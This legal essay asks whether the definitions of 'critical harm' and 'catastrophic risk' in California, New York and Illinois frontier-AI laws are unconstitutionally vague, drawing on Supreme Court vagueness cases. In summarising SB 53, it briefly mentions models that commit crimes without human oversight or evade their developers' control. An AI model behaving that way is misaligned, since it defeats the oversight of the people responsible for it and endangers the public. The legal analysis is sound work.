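# Are legal definitions of catastrophic AI harm too vague?

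## The laws and bills, and three ways a term can be uncertain

California, New York and Illinois each have a law about the most serious harms an AI model might help cause, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that kills dozens of people. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. When California's legislators first used that figure in 2024, they paired it with a training cost of over $100 million. A developer's duties under these laws, and under two earlier texts that a governor vetoed or a legislature rewrote, depend on a few phrases: "critical harm", "catastrophic risk", "materially enable", "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable care". Critics object that nobody can tell what these phrases require, and some add that a law worded this way violates the constitutional right to due process. Congress has passed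 no comparable law, though members have proposed bills.

### Five texts from three states

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), commonly known as SB 1047, passed the state Assembly on August 28, 2024 and the Senate a day later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed on June 12, 2025, uses much of the same vocabulary.

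Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 1, 2026. AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York then brought its own law closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the entire original article. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

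Illinois came third, with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It is the first of the state laws to require developers to hire outside auditors (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US market for AI, Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

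In order of passage, the five texts compare as follows.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024; vetoed) | RAISE Act (New York, June 2025) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defined harm** | "Critical harm": mass casualties, or for some routes $500 million of damage; also "other grave harms" of comparable severity | "Critical harm": at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or damages of $1 billion or more | "Catastrophic risk": a "foreseeable and material risk" that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cost over $1 billion in damaged or lost property | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
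| **Causal words** | "caused or materially enabled" | "caused or materially enabled"; "substantial factor" where another person inflicts the harm | "materially contribute" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| **Standard of conduct** | "Reasonable care"; no "unreasonable risk" | "Appropriate safeguards"; no "unreasonable risk" | Keep to one's own published framework; make no materially false or misleading statement | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
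| **Duty** | Safety protocol, testing, safeguards, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours; no release at unreasonable risk | Safety protocol, safeguards, incident reports within 72 hours; no deployment at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; publish a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; file an ownership statement | As amended RAISE Act, plus a yearly outside audit; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
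| **Highest civil penalty** | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for a later violation | $10 million; $30 million for a later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for a later violation | $1 million; $3 million for a later violation |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General only | Attorney General; a new state office can fine over ownership statements | Attorney General; the state emergency agency can fine over ownership statements |

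SB 1047's percentage penalties and New York's flat ceilings have related origins. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's percentages come to $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts New York's legislators wrote as ceilings a year later. SB 1047's percentages applied only where a violation killed or injured someone, harmed or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In SB 53 and the two laws that copy it, the main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers are outside that clause, though they too must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.

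Cooley lists a yearly audit and whistleblower protections among the things New York's 2026 amendment removed, but the bill that passed in June 2025 had neither.

### What the definitions contain

All five definitions specify how large the harm must be, how it must come about, and how closely the model must be connected to it. Most also include exceptions.

SB 1047 set a dollar threshold for damage that would rise with inflation, but it set no number for people harmed, only "mass casualties". The later texts specify a number of people. SB 53 also requires that the deaths or the damage come from one incident, and it excludes a fall in a company's share value from the damage. The term also changed from "critical harm", which is an event, to "catastrophic risk", which is the chance of an event. The law covers that chance only if it is "foreseeable and material".

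The routes differ more. SB 1047 had four:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out, or for which it provides "precise instructions";
- conduct by a model, under limited human oversight, that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- a residual clause, that is, a catch-all at the end of the list, for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

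In June 2025, the New York State Senate kept only the weapons and the criminal conduct. SB 53 covers three cases: a model gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing one of the same kinds of weapon; it commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

The terms for connection to the harm, "materially enabled" and "materially contribute", both require more than a trivial part in it, but none of the texts defines "materially". New York's first version went further than the others when the harm came through a human wrongdoer. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the wrongdoer's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities. The harm also had to be something that a different design, better security or better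 safety protocols could have prevented or reduced. The 2026 amendment removed this passage.

The exceptions deal mostly with information that anyone could find elsewhere. SB 1047 excluded harm from information in a model's output that an ordinary person could reasonably get from another source. SB 53 excludes information that is public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model with broad training data). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York's June 2025 definition had no exception for public information.

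A definition has legal effect only when another clause attaches a duty to it, and these laws and bills attach two kinds of duty. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of the defined harm. New York dropped this ban in its 2026 rewrite, following California's decision to rely on disclosure. Under SB 53 and its copies, a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is a safety plan on ten topics. These include how the company sets and checks the thresholds at which a model's capabilities "could pose a catastrophic risk", its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security against theft of the model. The definition of catastrophic risk also helps determine which incidents the company must report, and the company must not mislead the public about that risk. Doubt about the meaning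 of "critical harm" would therefore have left a company unsure whether it could release its model, while doubt about "catastrophic risk" leaves it unsure what its plan and reports must cover.

### Vague, overbroad or unknown

Critics who call these terms too uncertain may be making any of three complaints, each of which requires a different fix.

A term is vague when even someone with all the facts cannot say whether it applies to a borderline case. Suppose an attacker, with a model's help, releases a nerve agent in a train station. Nine people die and thirty need hospital treatment. Investigators recover the attacker's conversations with the model, and nobody disputes what happened. It would still be unclear whether these were "mass casualties" under SB 1047, because the bill gave no number. Further investigation would not settle the question, but a definition that gave a number would.

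Overbreadth is a different fault. An overbroad term can be perfectly clear and still take in too much. Both SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act covered any AI model above the thresholds for computing and cost, whatever its purpose. Imagine a company that spends $150 million and more than 10^26 operations on a model that forecasts the weather and can do nothing else. The company knows that the law covers it, because it can count the operations and add up the bills. Its grievance is that a weather model helps nobody to build a weapon. Sharper wording would not meet that grievance, but narrower wording would, and SB 53 has it: a frontier model must now be a foundation model "designed for generality of output". (American lawyers also use "overbreadth" for a doctrine of free-speech law, under which a court may strike down a statute that forbids too much protected speech. The plain sense is enough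 here.)

The remaining complaint is about uncertain facts, which redrafting the law would not resolve. A company might train a model that, in tests, answers practical questions about growing viruses better than most biologists do. The question is then whether there is a material risk that its release will contribute to the deaths of more than 50 people. "More than 50 people" is clear, but nobody has a reliable way to get from the test scores to the chance of an attack, which depends on who wants to carry one out, what else they need and what would stop them. Better measurement would help, but until it exists, a legislature can only decide who bears the consequences of not knowing.

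Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model leads to a harm of the stated size. If we ignore other factors that might make a risk reasonable, the law forbids release when *p* is greater than some threshold *t*. If the legislature has not fixed *t*, the law is vague. If *t* is fixed but nobody can estimate *p*, the law is clear but the facts are unknown. If *t* is so low that the law bans models almost everyone would want on the market, the law is overbroad, even if *t* is stated precisely and *p* can be measured precisely.

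Real phrases rarely have only one of these problems. "Foreseeable and material risk" is vague because "material" sets no level, and it is also hard to apply because the size of the risk is unknown, whatever level is chosen. "Unreasonable risk" has both problems too. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the June 2025 bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what an unreasonable risk is. That objection is about *t* and who gets to set it. An engineer who objects that no test can show a model to be safe is talking about *p*. Both may oppose the same bill, but an amendment that satisfied one of them could do nothing to address the other's objection.

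### Rules and standards

Legislatures here choose between what legal writers have long called rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, fixes the answer in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive with due care, leaves the answer to someone's later judgment of the case. The AI laws contain many of both. The 10^26 operations, the $500 million in revenue, the 50 people and the 72 hours are rules, while "reasonable care", "appropriate safeguards" and "material" are standards. Often one sentence contains both, as in SB 53's definition, where "more than 50 people" closely follows "materially contribute".

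A rule takes more effort to write than a standard, because lawmakers must work out the answer before any case has come up, but it is then easy to follow. With a standard, most of the effort comes later, when a company has to guess what a court will think reasonable and the court has to decide. Rules are therefore worth the early effort when the same situation recurs thousands of times, as speeding does. Frontier AI is nearly the opposite, because the law covers few companies, their models differ from one another, and the events it mainly addresses may never happen.

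The speed of change in AI adds to the case for standards. A legislature that listed the required safety tests in 2024 could have included only the tests that existed then. SB 1047 set out four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks. All four were to be "relevant but not conclusive". Because of the comparison with other developers, the level of care a court would expect could rise as the industry's practice improved, without legislators having to amend the law.

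Rules about a fast-moving technology go out of date by covering too much or too little. If computing gets cheap enough, the 10^26 threshold will take in ordinary companies, while a capable model trained with slightly less computing is not covered. New York's legislators tried to close one such gap in June 2025 by covering smaller models that a company trains on the output of a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the 2026 amendment removed this provision. California's legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

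An advantage of rules is that people can tell what the law requires of them. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a term-by-term chart of the two states' 2025 texts, policy analyst Justine Gluck found SB 53 more prescriptive about what a company's safety plan must contain. She thought New York's looser wording might give companies more discretion but leave them less sure of what would satisfy the law.

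Legislators can also keep a rule and arrange for its revision. SB 1047 would have had a state agency reset the computing thresholds by regulation every year from 2027. SB 53 has a weaker arrangement, under which the state's Department of Technology reviews three definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether a company could tell, before it starts to train a model, that the law will apply to it, and must aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can check. Those are sensible tests of whether a legal term is definite enough, but the review covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "catastrophic risk". The three reviewed terms settle who falls under the law and already rest largely on numbers. In New York and Illinois, the yearly agency reports, which start in 2028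 and 2029, may propose changes to any part of the act.

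## When US courts strike down a law for vagueness

The US Constitution forbids the federal government (in the Fifth Amendment) and the states (in the Fourteenth) from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under the vagueness doctrine, the Supreme Court reads this guarantee as requiring a minimum of clarity, and a law that falls short is void, however good its purpose. The minimum is fairly low. Lawyers could argue about borderline cases under almost every statute, as they could have argued about nine deaths in a train station under SB 1047, and the Court does not strike down a law for that alone.

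### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Lawyers still quote the test from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926). An Oklahoma law required the state's contractors to pay at least "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality". Each day of underpayment was a separate crime, punishable by a fine or three to six months in jail. A company building bridges near Cleveland, Oklahoma, paid some laborers $3.20 a day. The state's labor commissioner told the company that the current rate was $3.60 and threatened to prosecute.

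The commissioner had checked what other local employers paid, and the daily wages ran from $3.00 to $4.05. The Court could find no reason to think that the legislature meant the lowest of these, the highest, the average or anything between, so the company could have learned every wage in the county and still not have known what it owed. The word "locality" was also unclear, because two people walking away from the bridge would not agree on where its locality ended. The Court held that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning and differ as to its application".

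The US Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) gives the reasons for the test. People must have fair notice of what the law forbids, so that they can act accordingly. A vague law also leaves "basic policy matters to policemen, judges, and juries", who may then apply it arbitrarily or against people they dislike. When a vague law comes close to restricting free speech, it also leads people to say less than they are entitled to, because they are unsure where the boundary lies.

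Richard Grayned joined about 200 people demonstrating beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, and a jury convicted him under an ordinance against willfully making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The ordinance did not specify how much disturbance was too much, and Grayned challenged it as vague. The Supreme Court called the question close but upheld the ordinance. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language," and the Court reasoned that a jury could measure the noise by its effect on normal school activities.

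In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law because it allowed arbitrary enforcement. The law made it a crime to wander the streets and refuse to identify oneself to a police officer who had grounds for suspicion. A state court had read it as requiring "credible and reliable" identification. Police stopped or arrested Edward Lawson under the law about 15 times in less than two years, but prosecutors charged him only twice and convicted him once. At argument, the state's side said that a jogger without papers might satisfy the law by giving a name and address, or might have to answer questions about the route, depending on the officer. The Court objected that the law left that decision entirely to the police. It called the need for "minimal guidelines to govern law enforcement" a more important part of the vagueness doctrine than notice.

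The Reason Foundation's complaint about the attorney general's discretion under New York's June 2025 bill is also about arbitrary enforcement, but it is weaker than Lawson's. An officer decided on the spot whether Lawson would go to jail, while an attorney general who wants a civil penalty has to persuade a court.

### What raises or lowers the bar

How clear a law must be depends partly on what kind of law it is, and the US Supreme Court set out the factors in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). The Illinois village required a $150 license to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewelry, pipes and "roach clips" for holding the ends of marijuana cigarettes, sued before the village had prosecuted anyone.

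Economic regulation gets a more lenient test. Its subject is often narrower than that of a general criminal law, and the Court expects businesses, which have to plan ahead, to read the laws that apply to them. A business may also be able to ask what a rule means. Flipside could have petitioned the village for an official interpretation, and it sued instead. (Its owner did ask the village attorney which goods the ordinance covered. The attorney advised him to clear out a section of the store "for his protection", which suggests that the right to ask is worth only as much as the answer.)

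The Court also tolerates more vagueness where the penalties are civil, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. The village's fines of $10 to $500 for each day of violation were civil in name. But the village conceded that the ordinance was "quasi-criminal", and the Court held it clear enough even by the standard for criminal laws.

Requiring a state of mind such as intent also helps a law survive a vagueness challenge, because people are less likely to break such a law by accident. A shopkeeper can hardly "market" a pipe for smoking marijuana without meaning to. The "reasonable care" standard in SB 1047 doesn't help in this way, because a company can be careless without intending anything.

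A law that threatens free speech or another constitutional right must meet a stricter vagueness test, and the Court called this threat "perhaps the most important factor". SB 53 and its copies regulate businesses and carry civil penalties, which fall mainly on large companies. Based on those features alone, courts would apply close to the most lenient review the doctrine offers, so a company challenging an AI law has good reason to argue that the law restricts or compels its speech.

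Courts also weigh the two grounds differently when a law regulates business. A year before *Kolender*, the Court held in *Hoffman Estates* that the main question about a business regulation is fair warning. The village's attorney, president and police chief had all been unsure what the ordinance covered, and they relied on police officers' judgment to apply it fairly. The Court acknowledged the danger of unfair enforcement but would not strike down the whole ordinance over abuses that had not happened yet.

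In *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, Rice criticizes these factors as "blunt categorizations". The criticism seems fair when the label doesn't reflect the stakes. A $500 fine and a $30 million fine are both civil, so a court that looked only at the label would apply the same leniency to both.

### Matters of degree: turpentine and sugar

Terms such as "material" and "unreasonable" require a judgment of degree, and two early cases show when courts uphold laws that use them. In the US Supreme Court's *Nash v. United States* (1913), officers of a turpentine trading company faced criminal charges under the Sherman Act of 1890 for conspiring to restrain and monopolize trade. The Court had by then read the act as forbidding only undue or unreasonable restraints of trade, so a trader could go to prison for misjudging how much restraint was too much. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes found this constitutional.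 He wrote that the law is full of cases in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree, which means estimating it as a jury later does.

In *United States v. Cohen Grocery* (1921), the US Supreme Court struck down a wartime ban on "any unjust or unreasonable rate or charge" for necessities. Prosecutors had charged a St. Louis grocer with selling about 50 pounds of sugar for $10.07 and a 100-pound bag for $19.50, or roughly 20 cents a pound. The maximum penalty was a $5,000 fine and two years in prison. The Court said that enforcing the ban would be like enforcing a law against all acts that a judge and jury thought harmful to the public interest.

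Both statutes turned on what was reasonable, so the word itself cannot explain the difference. A footnote in *Cohen Grocery* comes closer. It reprints, from one of the briefs, what trial judges around the country had made of the ban:

- Judge Howe, in New York, told jurors to start from what the seller had paid and add expenses and a fair profit, ignoring any later rise in the market price.
- Judge Rudkin, in Washington State, told jurors that a seller could charge on the basis of current market value, and that the original cost hardly mattered.
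- Judge Sibley, in Georgia, took the usual peacetime price as the baseline, with some flexibility.
- Judge Hand, also in New York, asked what profit would be reasonable across the whole trade, so that an unusually efficient seller could keep the extra.
- Judge Connor, in North Carolina, thought that profit might be irrelevant and that a seller could break the law while losing money.

Another judge, McCall of Tennessee, gave the example of a dealer who buys a pair of shoes for $8 and, after prices rise, an identical pair for $12, then sells both at $18. McCall considered the dealer a profiteer on the $8 pair. Under Judge Rudkin's instruction, the $8 cost would matter only as evidence of market value, so the dealer could charge the same price for both pairs. The judges disagreed about what to measure the $18 price against, not about whether it was a little too high.

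The Court gave little explanation of the difference. In *Cohen Grocery* it dealt with *Nash* and similar cases in a few lines, saying that the text or the subject of those laws had supplied "a standard of some sort". In *Connally* it admitted that the dividing line was sometimes "not easy of statement", then described the kinds of wording that had survived. Some words had a technical meaning well known to the people the law covered. Others had a settled meaning in the common law (the law that judges build up case by case), even if people could differ over how they applied. The Sherman Act belongs in the second group because it drew on a long history of common-law cases about restraint of trade, while the ban on unreasonable prices had no such history.

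A workable reading of the two cases is that a law may leave people to estimate an amount, provided it is clear what they are estimating. On this reading, an AI law is in a stronger position if it uses a phrase with a long record in negligence cases, such as "reasonable care", than if it uses one the legislature has just coined. The reading also suggests that a challenger to "unreasonable risk" would prove little by showing that two judges disagreed over whether a model was too dangerous to release. It would look more like the sugar cases if one judge counted the model's benefits and the other thought them irrelevant.

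### A serious risk in an imaginary crime

The modern decision most relevant to the AI laws is the US Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015), because the disputed words were about risk. Under federal law, a felon caught with a gun faced up to 10 years in prison. Three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offense raised the minimum to 15 years and the maximum to life. The definition of a violent felony listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes using explosives, then ended with a residual clause covering any other felony involving conduct that creates a "serious potential risk" of physically injuring someone. Samuel Johnson received 15 years, partly because his earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun was counted as a violent felony.

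Under the Court's precedents, a judge applying this clause had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and decide whether it involved enough risk, without looking at what the defendant had done in the earlier case. Nothing in the statute helped judges choose between different versions of the ordinary case. In a previous decision on attempted burglary, the majority had imagined a policeman or neighbor spotting an armed burglar, followed by a chase and a violent encounter. The dissent had imagined someone shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running off.

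How much risk counted as "serious" was also unclear. The listed crimes were supposed to set the level, but the risk can vary even within a single crime. A burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one by day, and an extortionist may threaten to break someone's legs or to reveal an embarrassing secret.

The residual clause fixed neither the probability of harm *p* nor the legal threshold *t*. Courts could not even measure *p*, because it did not refer to an actual event. The Court thought either uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but together they produced "more unpredictability and arbitrariness than the Due Process Clause tolerates".

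The Court's own earlier decisions counted against the clause. It had decided four cases on the clause since 2007, using a different method nearly every time. It compared attempted burglary with completed burglary. It excluded drunk driving because the crime was not typically "purposeful, violent, and aggressive". It relied on a statistical report for failure to report to prison, and on common sense, supported by statistics, for fleeing the police in a car. Lower courts disagreed even about which facts to consider. The Court gave this more weight than disagreement about results, since "even clear laws produce close cases". Courts had run into the same problem with the sugar prices.

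The government warned that a ruling for Johnson would endanger dozens of federal and state criminal laws with phrases like "substantial risk", "grave risk" and "unreasonable risk". Justice Antonin Scalia rejected that argument in *Johnson* because almost none of those laws tied the phrase to a confusing list of examples. "Shades of red" is clear by itself but confusing after a list of fire-engine red, light pink, maroon and navy blue. More importantly, almost all of the laws required judging how risky one person's conduct was on a particular occasion. Citing *Nash*, Scalia wrote that, as a general matter, the Court did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct".

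That passage is the best authority a defender of the AI laws has, although it was not needed to decide Johnson's case and its qualifier, "as a general matter", means it does not guarantee that every risk standard is safe from a vagueness challenge. A judge deciding whether a model's release posed an unreasonable risk would consider a particular model, released on a particular day with known safeguards and test results, and would not have to imagine an ordinary release by an ordinary company.

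The judge would still have to imagine what strangers might do with the model. *Johnson* touches on this problem too. The Court asked whether the risk of possessing a short-barreled shotgun was only that it might go off by accident, or also that its owner might later use it in a crime. If the later crime counted, "how remote is too remote?" The Court found no answer in the clause. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed that Johnson's sentence could not stand but did not find the clause vague, would have excluded the later crime because it depended on a further voluntary act. A developer could raise the majority's question when the danger is that someone else will misuse a model. But in *Johnson* courts also had to assess an imagined version of the defendant's offense, and the AI laws do not require that.

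SB 1047's catch-all for "other grave harms" of comparable severity looks more like the residual clause, because it also followed a list of rather different examples. But a court applying it would have compared an actual or threatened harm with the list, not an imagined one.

In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito accused the majority of "transforming vagueness doctrine", according to Little's *Opinion analysis* for SCOTUSblog. Alito would have saved the clause by applying it to what each defendant had actually done. The majority replied that the statute counted convictions, not conduct, and that courts often could not reconstruct the facts of an old crime, especially after a guilty plea. So even Alito's remedy assumed that courts could apply a risk standard when they had real facts.

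### Heavy civil penalties and changes of policy

In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the US Supreme Court extended *Johnson* from prison sentences to deportation, a civil matter. The government had tried to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident, after two burglary convictions in California. It relied on a clause covering any felony that "by its nature, involves a substantial risk" of physical force, as Reason's *Neil Gorsuch Joins Liberals in 5-4 SCOTUS Opinion* records. The clause had no confusing list of examples, but the Court still struck it down because judges had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime.

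The government had argued for a less strict test because the case was civil. Justice Elena Kagan and three colleagues answered that deportation is so severe that the strictest test should apply. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, would have examined civil laws in general closely, according to the UC Davis School of Law's *Opinion analysis*. He saw no reason to single out deportation in a world with "more and more civil laws bearing more and more extravagant punishments", as quoted in the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Justice Gorsuch on collateral consequences and due process*. He noted that civil penalties today are often far harsher than those in many criminal statutes.

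If a majority of the Court adopted Gorsuch's view, courts would be much less lenient toward the AI laws than they are likely to be now. A penalty of up to $30 million, as in New York's first version, is plausibly the kind he had in mind. But Gorsuch wrote alone on this point, and under *Hoffman Estates* courts still tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal ones.

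In *Johnson*, by contrast, Thomas questioned whether the Constitution supports the doctrine at all and compared its history with that of other rights he thought judges had made up. Gorsuch's opinion in *Dimaya*, partly a reply, traced the doctrine to English law and the separation of powers as well as to fair notice. He argued that a vague statute hands the legislature's job of writing the law to others. Chemerinsky, in *What Sessions v. Dimaya means for immigration law*, calls the separation-of-powers argument a novel justification. That argument would matter for laws that leave key terms for an attorney general or an agency to define, because a company could make it even if it knew exactly what the law required.

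Large companies with good lawyers are still entitled to fair notice of what the law prohibits. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, changed its policy and announced that even a single passing expletive could be indecent. It then found that Fox and ABC had broken the indecency rules with brief expletives and a few seconds of nudity aired before the announcement, and it fined ABC and affiliated stations about $1.24 million. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set the commission's decisions aside because the networks had not had fair notice when they made the broadcasts. The Court did not rule on whether the new policy was itself too vague. An enforcer may therefore change its reading of an uncertain term, but the case makes it risky to punish a company under the new reading for what it did under the old one.

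### Attacking the whole law or one use of it

A company can challenge a law as vague in two ways. In a facial challenge, it asks a court to strike down the whole law or one of its clauses, often before anyone has enforced it. In an as-applied challenge, it asks the court only to stop the state from using the law against it for particular conduct.

A facial challenge is much harder to win. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company challenging a law that does not affect constitutional rights must show that the law is vague in all its applications. The company also cannot complain that the law is unclear for others if it plainly covers the company's own conduct. Flipside, the shop in that case, lost on this point because it sold roach clips, which the village's guidelines named, and displayed books about drugs beside its pipes. A lower court had worried that the village might prosecute someone for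 putting a paper clip next to *Rolling Stone* magazine. The Supreme Court said that this possibility had no constitutional importance unless such a prosecution took place.

The same reasoning would have made SB 1047 hard to strike down as a whole. Suppose a model had given a terrorist precise instructions for a cyberattack on a power grid, and 500 people had died. The developer could not have escaped by pointing out that nine deaths would be a borderline case of "mass casualties". A company that the state sued over nine deaths could still have brought an as-applied challenge.

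A challenger who fails this test can still have an argument, because *Johnson* cast doubt on the test. The government had argued that the residual clause should survive because it clearly covered some obviously dangerous crimes. The Court replied that its decisions "squarely contradict" that theory. For example, it had struck down the ban on unreasonable prices even though $1,000 for a pound of sugar would surely be unreasonable.

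The majority did not mention *Hoffman Estates* by name, and it is not obvious how the two decisions fit together. The difference in penalties may reconcile them. *Johnson* involved a 15-year prison term, and the Court had already said in *Kolender* that it demands more certainty of criminal statutes and sometimes strikes one down even though it has some valid uses. *Kolender* also distinguished *Hoffman Estates* as a case about business behavior. On that reading, the older rule, which is harder on challengers, still governs civil regulation of companies. But *Johnson* does not expressly limit its reasoning to criminal law, so a company challenging an AI law could argue that a few clear cases no longer save a clause that is hopelessly vague in the rest.

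### When a state court supplies the missing meaning

If a state's highest court has interpreted a state law, a federal court must judge the law as though it had been written that way, as the Supreme Court explained in *Kolender*. A state court can therefore save a vague statute by reading it narrowly, but a federal court has no power to rewrite a state law.

A state court can save a vague law by interpreting it narrowly, but only if the interpretation is clearer than the original. In *Grayned*, the words "tends to disturb" in Rockford's noise ordinance troubled the US Supreme Court. But the Illinois Supreme Court had read a similar phrase in a Chicago ordinance to require an imminent threat of violence. The US Supreme Court inferred that the Illinois court would limit Rockford's ordinance to actual or imminent disruption of the school, which helped to save the ordinance. In *Connally*, an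 Oklahoma court had explained that "locality" meant "neighborhood" or "near the place", which still didn't tell contractors how near. In *Kolender*, the state court's interpretation used the phrase "credible and reliable", which was also too vague.

When a company sues as soon as a state law takes effect, often no state court will have interpreted the law yet. The enforcement agency can fill part of that gap, because a federal court must also consider any limiting interpretation the agency has offered. The Court added in *Hoffman Estates* that official regulations will often be enough to clarify an uncertain standard, especially in economic regulation. A state could therefore make a facial challenge harder to win by publishing a narrow interpretation of an unclear term before the first lawsuit.

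## "Critical harm" and "catastrophic risk": which harms count

SB 53 and the laws copied from it set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, so nobody has to ask whether nine deaths are "mass casualties". But the laws give little guidance on which injuries and losses count toward the total, or how far apart in time they can be.

### Counting people

Deaths are easier to count when they happen at once than when they are spread over decades. For example, a terrorist might use a model's help to build a radiological device that exposes 20,000 people to radiation and raises each person's lifetime risk of cancer by half a percentage point. Epidemiologists would expect about 100 extra cancers over the following decades (20,000 × 0.005), but they could not identify which patients had cancer because of the device, since many of the people exposed would have developed cancer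 anyway.

Whether this is "serious injury to" more than 50 people depends on whether a court accepts a statistical total. A court probably should accept one when a company is assessing a model before release, since all the injuries are hypothetical at that stage. After an attack, it is less clear that the company would have to report it as a catastrophic risk that had materialized, since no doctor could identify 51 injured people.

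"Serious injury" has no definition either. SB 1047's clause on crimes by models used "great bodily injury", which California's Penal Code defines as a significant or substantial physical injury, but SB 53 does not use that phrase. In AGORA's copy of the act, the duty to warn the authorities within 24 hours depends on a risk of death or "serious physical injury", while the definition of catastrophic risk has only "serious injury". A lawyer could argue that the legislators left out "physical" on purpose, so that severe psychological harm counts toward the 50-person threshold. An opposing lawyer would answer that an injury mentioned alongside death, in a definition about weapons and murder, must be bodily, and adding "physical" to the definition would settle the question.

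Even the bill's author was unsure whether its definitions covered chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves. At a hearing on September 11, 2025, a legislator asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, for the worst scenario he had in mind. Wiener mentioned weapons of mass destruction, attacks on the banking system or the electric grid, and cybercrimes that affect huge numbers of people. He also brought up the chatbot cases, which he said "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

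The text is clearer than Wiener was. Besides cyberattacks, it lists only murder, assault, extortion and theft, and encouraging a suicide is a separate crime in California. One family's loss is also far below the threshold. Even if investigators linked 60 suicides to the same model, a prosecutor would have to show that the model's conduct amounted to murder or assault and that the deaths arose from one incident.

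### Counting dollars

SB 1047 set its threshold at $500 million "of damage" and did not specify what had to be damaged. SB 53 is more precise, requiring more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", which can be tangible or intangible. Stolen money clearly counts, but it is less clear whether lost business does.

A model might run a ransomware attack that locks the computers of 30 firms and demands payment to unlock them. Each firm might lose $40 million: a $5 million ransom, $10 million for repairing systems and recovering data, and $25 million in sales missed while its computers were down. The losses would total $1.2 billion, but the ransoms and repairs would make up only $450 million of that. The attack would pass the $1 billion threshold only if the missed sales count as "property".

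A sale that a firm hoped to make is not obviously its property. But the act covers intangible property and requires courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes. The legislative record doesn't help much. A July 2025 draft referred to damage to "rights in money or property", and lawmakers later changed the wording. However, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the September hearing, quotes the new wording in one place and uses the old wording in another.

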